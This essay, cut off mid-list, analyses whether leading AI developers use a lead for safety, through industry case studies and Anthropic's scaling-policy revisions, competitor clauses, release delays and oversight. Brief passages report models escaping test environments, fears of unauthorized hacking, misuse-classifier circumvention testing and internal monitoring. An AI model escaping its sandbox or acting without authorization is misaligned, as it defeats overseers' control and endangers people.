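A lack of competitors was only one reason these firms could act with impunity. Facebook's users had few alternatives. Cigarette makers had competitors, but they had all agreed to tell the same story. Drivers in the 1920s could buy unleaded petrol, but many preferred leaded because the fumes harmed everyone who breathed them, not just the buyer. More competition might have helped Facebook's users and perhaps smokers, but would have done little about lead.

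How long each practice lasted also depended on how visible the harm was. Governments investigate every airliner crash, and two similar ones within five months were hard to ignore. Lead and tobacco did their damage slowly, and the firms responsible funded much of the research that might have revealed it. If an AI developer's model caused a sudden disaster, the practice behind it would probably last about as long as Boeing's, which lasted 22 months. If the model gradually made people more dependent or worse informed, the practice could last for decades, especially if the developer held most of the data that would show the harm.

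A long lead would therefore protect an AI developer from the kind of pressure Boeing faced, but it would do nothing to prevent a repeat of the other three cases. If the lead also left customers without an alternative, as in Facebook's case, it would make a repeat more likely.

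## Industry leaders that raised a standard, and studies of many firms

Some leading firms have raised standards across their industry. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt and let competitors copy it for free. DuPont, the dominant maker of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, backed an international limit on them and later promised to stop making them.

These successes are hand-picked, like the cases of leaded petrol and the 737 MAX, so they can't show how often leaders behave this way. Four statistical studies are more useful for that because each covers a large part of an industry or research field, including firms that never made the news.

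### Volvo's free patent

At the end of the 1950s, few carmakers fitted seat belts. Existing belts ran either across the hips or diagonally across the body, and according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, they were neither very safe nor comfortable. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt with three fixing points that held both the hips and the chest. In 1959, Volvo made it standard in the front seats of two models.

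The Swedish patent office was unsure whether the three-point seatbelt deserved a patent. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* recounts that Volvo had a patent by 1962 but did not charge other carmakers for using the design.

Volvo's three-point belt took much longer to spread than the company claims in *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts*, which says that virtually every car in the world had it "very soon". Volvo brought the belt to the United States in 1963, but SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* dates seat belts in all new American cars to 1968, when a federal standard required them. In Germany, carmakers could fit simple lap belts in the back until July 2004, 45 years after Volvo's first three-point belts. Persuading Germans to wear belts also took a long time, despite campaigns in the 1970s, according to *The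 life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, by DPMA, the German patent office.

Volvo's seat belt design was free and saved lives, but it still took laws to get it into every seat. The free patent spared rivals a licence fee but gave them no new reason to pay for the belts themselves. Some rivals would probably have fitted them anyway, and nobody knows how many more did so because the patent was free. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* estimates that the free patent saved over a million lives, but that figure must include many lives that the later laws helped to save.

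The norm cost Volvo little. A seat belt is inexpensive compared with a car and doesn't slow it down, and although Volvo gave up royalties, it gained a reputation as the leader in car safety. Volvo was a small carmaker, so it started the practice without leading its market, as Anthropic did with its safety framework.

An AI developer could do something similar by publishing the design of a safeguard for anyone to use. This would help most when rivals lack the know-how, and less with a measure like Claude Fable 5's handovers to a weaker model, where the main drawback is that it annoys customers. A seat belt also protects the person who buys the car, which should have made it easier to sell than a safeguard that protects strangers.

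### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam packaging. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. According to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), DuPont had begun to invest in basic ozone research in 1972. But for years it resisted limits on the CFCs it made.

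*Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, says that the company suspended research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president because it no longer expected political pressure. DuPont gave a similar explanation in its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), which said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives needed to bring most of the possible alternatives into commercial use. So the dominant firm in the industry knew of possible remedies but would not pay to develop them until somebody changed the incentives.

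In 1986 DuPont also came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change to the company's economic interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation in the United States. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the patents on them had expired in the 1940s, so other companies could make them. International regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new, more profitable market in substitutes. Smith adds that DuPont's management stayed consistent through most of its changes in strategy, so new leaders don't explain those changes.

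DuPont cared a lot about which firms the rules would bind. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". A US-only rule would have restricted DuPont while foreign competitors kept selling CFCs, whereas a treaty could restrict them all.

Governments agreed on such a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont dominated a market worth $2.7 billion a year and led the search for substitutes, though Japanese and other companies were competing hard. Substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. But the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont had already introduced others for foam packaging and for cleaning electronic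 circuits.

Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes the race for replacements that the treaty and DuPont's decision together set off among large companies and start-ups. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 treaty only a partial solution and argues that businesses, including CFC users, played a key role in making it strong enough to eliminate the chemicals.

DuPont still objected to a faster timetable. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such warnings from industry. American producers had to stop making CFCs by the end of 1995, six months before that date. The Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* reported that the approaching ban was hurting companies and consumers, but that some industries had switched away from CFCs with striking success.

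Supporting limits was profitable for DuPont only because the limits would also bind its rivals. The case suggests that a market leader can influence a common rule but is less likely to restrain itself alone. According to an INSEAD business school case study (2026), DuPont wavered for nearly two decades before its 1988 decision.

An AI developer with the best safeguards could gain in a similar way from a law requiring those safeguards, because it could comply sooner than its rivals. But DuPont expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, while a developer that delays a model for more testing has only its older models to sell in the meantime.

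### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

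The association did little to enforce it. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check their assessments, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and line of business. The programme grew from 130 to 160 member companies, which were large enough to own about a third of the facilities.

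The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and joining did not make them improve faster. Before 1990 the two groups cut their emissions at about the same rate. From 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members. When King and Lenox measured each company against others of its kind, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year.

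This does not prove that the programme made its members worse. The gap in the second comparison was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But members did not improve faster than non-members in any of these comparisons.

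Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped non-members more, by drawing public attention to them.

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said the study had directly helped improve the programme.

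AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness when developers choose their own thresholds and judge their own compliance. A developer that publishes a framework may be no safer than one that does not, and the companies that would gain most from a better reputation may be the most eager to publish.

### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State requires car owners to have their vehicles' emissions tested, and it licenses private garages to do the tests at a fixed price. Owners want their cars to pass, but other people breathe the exhaust. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

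In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for neighbourhood, year, and the car's model, age and mileage. The table gives their estimates of how many more cars passed for each extra rival.

| Tests included | Extra passes per 10,000 tests for each extra rival |
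|---|---|
| All tests | 9 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier to fake | 25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Garages open for more than a year | 7 |
| Garages in their first year | 29 |

About 93% of cars passed, so nine extra passes per 10,000 tests cut failures by a little over 1%. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising with each added rival until about the sixth.

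The best evidence that garages were cheating is that competition had no measurable effect on newer cars, unlike older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some of the indicators that show whether the car is ready for testing. The rules allowed two unset indicators on older cars but only one on newer cars, so this method was harder to use on newer cars.

Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new garages lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support a weaker claim. New garages responded most strongly to competition, but those without rivals were stricter than established garages. New garages became more lenient than established ones only with five or more rivals nearby, and only about 6% of garages had that many.

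Another check looked at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles. These garages have no customers to lose, so nearby rivals should not affect them, yet they passed fewer cars where there were more garages around. This makes it unlikely that a crowded area raises pass rates by itself, but it also suggests that the researchers could not account for every difference between areas.

The study supports the premise that competition discourages firms from taking costly precautions, at least when customers dislike them and strangers benefit. But competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies, of an older and easier test, that estimated garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

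The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that pays for outside safety tests and chooses the evaluators. Evaluators competing for its business would have a reason to be lenient, as the garages did. A test that is hard to fake might remove much of the problem.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Market pressure does not always make firms less safe. As American electricity markets opened to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

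Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. She looked at fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned emergency shutdowns. After the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman notes that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare.

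The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect. It was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the sales did no measurable harm better than the conclusion that they made the reactors safer.

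The owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off. They had less reason to prevent a large release of radiation, since much of the damage would fall on other people. Such accidents are too rare for either study to measure. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to oversee the plants after the sales.

The result probably applies to AI failures that interrupt a customer's work, such as an agent deleting files. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, especially in an industry without a comparable regulator.

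### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Their work is a good test of how racing affects quality, because a public database reports how well each structure fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures. They measured each structure's promise by predicting, from what was known about the protein beforehand, how often other scientists would cite the work. Structures at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

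Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein used 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups that cared less about being first and published only about a fifth of their results in journals. Quality also fell as promise rose in these groups, but less steeply. The difference between these groups and other scientists suggests that competition lowered the quality of promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by over four months.

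Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project with a likely competitor expected to finish it in 11 months, while those who imagined no competitor expected to take 17. The group with a competitor scored only 3.4% lower on planned quality checks. People may not do everything they say they would, and only about a tenth of those invited replied, but a wider survey of scientists in several fields had broadly similar results.

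Scientists seem to rush partly because they overestimate the danger of coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the losing team's paper was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Yet in a separate survey by Hill and Stein, described by iSchools, 877 structural biologists significantly overestimated both the chance that a rival would beat them and how much they would lose if one did.

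AI executives could be making the same mistake. When Google lost first place on a capability index in the autumn of 2026, it remained one of the three leading developers. A leader that measured how much other firms lost by being second might find that it could take more precautions than it thought.

Later teams recovered most of the quality lost to rushed biology by repeating experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost a total of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also correct many faults after a release, but they could not undo a catastrophe.

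### The conditions that favour a higher standard

Firms respond to visible harm, but they may be reacting more to the bad publicity than to the harm itself. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which an association can improve by changing what people believe instead of what its members do. The ozone hole was different because scientists outside the industry could measure it. For AI, waiting for visible harm is a poor plan if the first serious accident could be catastrophic.

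Volvo and DuPont each had a remedy to offer, or were close to having one. Being ahead on the remedy mattered more than leading the market, which Volvo did not do. AI developers have remedies for some risks. Anthropic, for example, has classifiers for requests about biological and chemical weapons, which it says it added at reasonable cost. But nobody has a proven solution to sell for controlling systems much more capable than people, so a careful developer may have to slow down instead.

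Sanctions help explain why self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power than in chemicals. The nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice showed its assessments of plants to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". They caution that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and that regulation had weakened competition between them. AI also has few frontier developers, but they compete much harder.

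Sanctions are not enough if cheating is hard to detect. New York revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended 109 in 2010, yet competition still made garages more lenient on cars whose emissions tests were easy to fake. Safety tests for AI models are harder to interpret than emissions tests, so an AI regulator with strong penalties might still miss many violations.

A credible threat of law moved DuPont to act, and King lists the threat of regulation among the features of successful voluntary programmes. But such a threat can produce a code like the original Responsible Care, which may have held off government regulation without reducing members' pollution. DuPont's support mattered more because it helped bring about a treaty that bound its competitors. An AI treaty would be harder to agree on because governments want advanced AI for military and economic power, which was never true of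 refrigerants. A national law is easier to pass, but a leader would have more reason to resist it if foreign rivals remained free to ignore it.

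## What AI developers did with their safety promises

Where no law binds every competitor, a safety framework is a promise that each developer enforces on itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these promises, and the company revised it eight times between 2023 and July 2026. It is therefore the best record of how a safety promise changes as it becomes harder to keep.

### The promise to pause

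Anthropic's original promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready included an exception for extreme emergencies. For example, if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

The October 2024 version kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic called its core commitment in *Anthropic's updated responsible scaling policy*. But a footnote extended the escape clause to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the danger. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's promise to pause therefore already depended on what its rivals did 16 months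 before the company gave it up.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported some small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which seems plausible. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and stopped requiring a fixed margin.

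In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reason, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the biological and chemical danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but in each of these cases Anthropic also made the rule easier to meet.

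### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, defended it in a personal post. He did not think a unilateral pause would generally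 be a good idea, and he thought rigid promises could distort a company's priorities.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few of them. It also cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for trained models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

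The practical reasons for keeping the promise are stronger than Kaplan's reasons for dropping it. In Gan's model, near-total restraint by one of three firms lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, a substantial benefit. The model assumes that the careful firm was causing a third of the danger, though, and Anthropic would say that its share is smaller. Anthropic also gave up the promise before it needed to. It acknowledges in the new policy that the situation the policy is meant for, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

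The timing gives critics another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic rewrote its promises when it was about to find out how hard the old ones would be to keep. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

Williams and Freund gave a mixed review to the new version, which requires Anthropic to publish more, including regular reports on the risks from its models, but removes the commitment that made the policy distinctive.

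### When Anthropic says it would delay

Most safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a provision that makes a safeguard or a delay depend on what rivals do or on who is ahead. Anthropic's competitor clauses are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The table gives the July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
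|---|---|
| Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay its own highly capable models as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
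| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match for the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research, in a way that seemed likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. For example, if models normally improved in a year by as much as they would with 9 times the computing power, they would have to improve by as much as they would with 81 times the computing power.

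The first promise comes closer than any other in the industry to what people hope for from a leader, since Anthropic says it would use its lead for safety. But neither promise covers a case where Anthropic and a developer with weak safeguards are both about to build a highly capable model. The first applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the second only if the other developer is careful. Anthropic would still keep its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, monitor its own AI research and report on the risks, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. But it has not promised to delay, even though this is the situation where competition puts the most pressure on safety.

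The second promise is also fragile because one careless competitor cancels it. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make the safety argument, the chance that all four could make it would be only 41%.

Anthropic itself decides whether it leads. According to the appendix, it will have to use its "best judgment", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy. The policy does not specify how many months count as "soon" or how large a lead is "significant". Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors if it relies on the argument that it adds little to the danger from other AI systems, but it has no equally clear duty to explain a decision that it has no significant lead. Since April 2026 the company's trustees have been able to request an outside review of any risk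 report, which is the main check on these decisions.

### Has Anthropic met its own conditions?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. In October Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The third version contained the announcement about the threshold, which Anthropic based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

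The question had been close for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

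On 8 July, a week before the date METR examined, Anthropic had revised the threshold. Under the new wording, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is evidence against that. The explanation makes sense, but the same threshold determines when Anthropic has promised to delay, and it is uncomfortable for a company to redefine such a threshold when it has nearly reached it.

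The first half of the condition for delay covers models a company "will imminently develop", so a company that expects its future models to cross the threshold has at least come close to meeting it. However, Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it meant or when it expected them.

The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic had not publicly claimed that kind of lead by early December. The closest it came was in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where its chief executive wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The appendix describes a different kind of lead. OpenAI's best public model was only three points behind on a capability index, and Anthropic could not see what its rivals kept private, so it could honestly say that it lacked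 clear evidence. Its strongest promise may therefore never apply unless the industry changes a great deal.

### What other developers' promises depend on

Several developers included clauses about competitors in the safety frameworks they published in 2025. In some, the developer states what it will do if its rivals are careless. In others, it measures a model's danger by what the model adds to the tools people already have, so each release by a competitor can change the assessment.

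| Framework | What depends on rivals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | The strictest measures apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
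| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A weapons threshold counts only help beyond what public research and existing tools provide |

OpenAI's clause sets the most conditions. To lower its protections, the company must rigorously confirm what its rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause sets no such conditions, but the company openly gives its reason, which is that its safeguards protect society only if other developers have similar ones.

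A promise to stay safer than a rival can still lower standards if developers underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose two developers each block 95% of dangerous requests. Each has promised to stay at least one percentage point better than the other, but relaxes its safeguards as far as the promise allows. Because outsiders see a developer's failures more easily than its successes, each underestimates the other's rate by three points. Each therefore believes the other blocks only 92% and lowers its own rate to 93%.

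1. The first developer thinks its rival blocks 92%, so it relaxes to 93%.
2. The second thinks the first now blocks 90%, and relaxes to 91%.
3. The first thinks the second now blocks 88%, and relaxes to 89%.
4. The second thinks the first now blocks 86%, and relaxes to 87%.

In the example, after two moves each, the share of dangerous requests that get through has risen from 5% to 11% at one developer and 13% at the other. Both believe they have kept their word, and neither would have moved without the error. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts is meant to prevent this, and it would work if developers let each other check.

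Clauses that compare a model with existing tools have a different problem, because those tools keep improving. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a developer that considers only the risk its model adds beyond existing tools could judge the model dangerous in September and acceptable in December, even though the model has not changed and the world has become more dangerous. Withholding the model would no longer achieve much by then, but if every developer reasons this way, the small risks they add accumulate without any developer being responsible for the total.

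Anthropic's second promise works in the opposite direction, since it would make the company wait until it had caught up with careful competitors. Two developers that both made this promise could raise each other's standards, but that would require more trust and openness between them than existed in late 2026.

### Models that developers held back

Promises matter less than what developers do when they are ahead. These are the best-known cases in which a developer withheld or restricted a model that was or might have been the best of its kind.

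| Model | What the developer did | Main reason it gave | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | Withheld the full version for nine months | Misuse, such as fake news | Two recent graduates published a replica after six months |
| First Claude, Anthropic, 2022 | Held it back for about six months | Doubts about safety and fear of starting a race | OpenAI released ChatGPT first |
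| GPT-4, OpenAI, 2022–23 | Tested and adjusted it for about seven months | To make it safer and more reliable | Took about a year after its release to match it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, April 2026 | Gave it only to selected organisations | Its ability to find and exploit security flaws | Were still behind when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Delayed them, initially by six weeks | Safeguards against misuse were not good enough | Had not had time to respond by early December |

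The release of GPT-4 is the best evidence that a developer will use a long lead for safety. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behaviour. Its rivals were about a year behind, so it could wait. But OpenAI also needed some of that time to turn the model into a product. And by the time of the release, Microsoft had been running a version of GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot for five weeks, and the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users.

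OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI had used its lead to make its own model safer, but it released the model rather than wait longer to slow down the industry.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which gave companies that maintain important software a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Even a few weeks' head start is useful, because the fixes remain in place after rivals catch up. The restriction may also have suited Anthropic because it was short of computing power. Anthropic was still clearly ahead two months later, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

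Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is the most important case because the company had close rivals and a great deal to lose. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring, and said it might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company's classifiers for detecting misuse did not yet meet the standard needed for more capable models. He also worried that a model might take unauthorized actions such as hacking, after a summer in which models from several developers had escaped from their test environments.

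Restricting a model inside the company is unusual, and it probably slows Anthropic's work on the next model, because employees rely on Anthropic's models for research and can't fully use a restricted one. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future models.

Anthropic risked losing its rank by delaying for six weeks, twice as long as Google kept first place on the capability index that autumn. In Gan's main scenario, a six-week delay would lower the chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 31.1% for a firm level with two rivals. But Anthropic chose a time when a delay would do it fairly little harm, because it had released new flagship models only weeks earlier and could keep selling them.

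The appendix on competitors did not require this delay, which concerned misuse and unauthorized actions rather than a lead in automated research. Anthropic used its general freedom to be more careful than its policy demands. It paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against critics who took the rewrite to mean that it would never again slow down alone. But Anthropic is not obliged to pause again, and CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested the company would not stand by while competitors passed it.

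Mowshowitz had doubted in October that Anthropic would slow down by itself, and after the delay he still thought its record was mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. His larger objection is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race towards better safety, and so encourages its rivals to join both races.

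Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though with less influence. For Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, that concession removes much of the case for leading. The trade-off will be more attractive to someone who thinks careful engineering can solve most of the problem, and Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great on that assumption.

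The delays have become shorter. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months and GPT-4 for about seven, while Anthropic's two restrictions in 2026 lasted weeks or a couple of months. Five cases are too few to prove much, and each model was different. But leads have become shorter too, and developers seem to delay for about as long as they think their lead allows.

### Who checks whether developers keep their promises

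Anthropic grades its own progress on many of its plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed one goal nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the results with what outside participants in its reward programmes had found between April and September. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been publicly visible. Anthropic has changed other goals, and says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. The next test of its commitments is a framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to complete by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

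The policy also calls for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further. Its evaluators saw extensive private data and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That reason is credible, and publishing such information could itself make the race more dangerous. Competition therefore limits how well the public can check a company's promises, as well as how willing the company is to make them.

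Other developers have broken promises that were easier to check. The clearest case is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team meant to receive that share never got it, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The company had not said when it would provide the computing power or how anyone would measure it, so the team had little basis for holding OpenAI to the pledge.

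Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies such a model. It published a short one some weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them. That same spring xAI missed its own deadline for finalising its draft safety framework. It published the final version about three months late, and neither company suffered much for its lapse.

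The broadest independent grading of AI developers' safety promises covers those that 16 companies made to the White House, starting in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. For protecting trained models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Firms have good reasons to keep security details secret, so some of them probably did more than they disclosed. But outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to keep their own promises, can't distinguish a company that keeps a promise in secret from one that doesn't keep it.

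## What could hold a leading developer to its norms

A safety promise binds a company only if someone outside its management can discover a breach and penalize it. By late 2026, several arrangements gave outsiders some of that power. The weakest relied mostly on embarrassment, and the strongest on fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

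1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and stops them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
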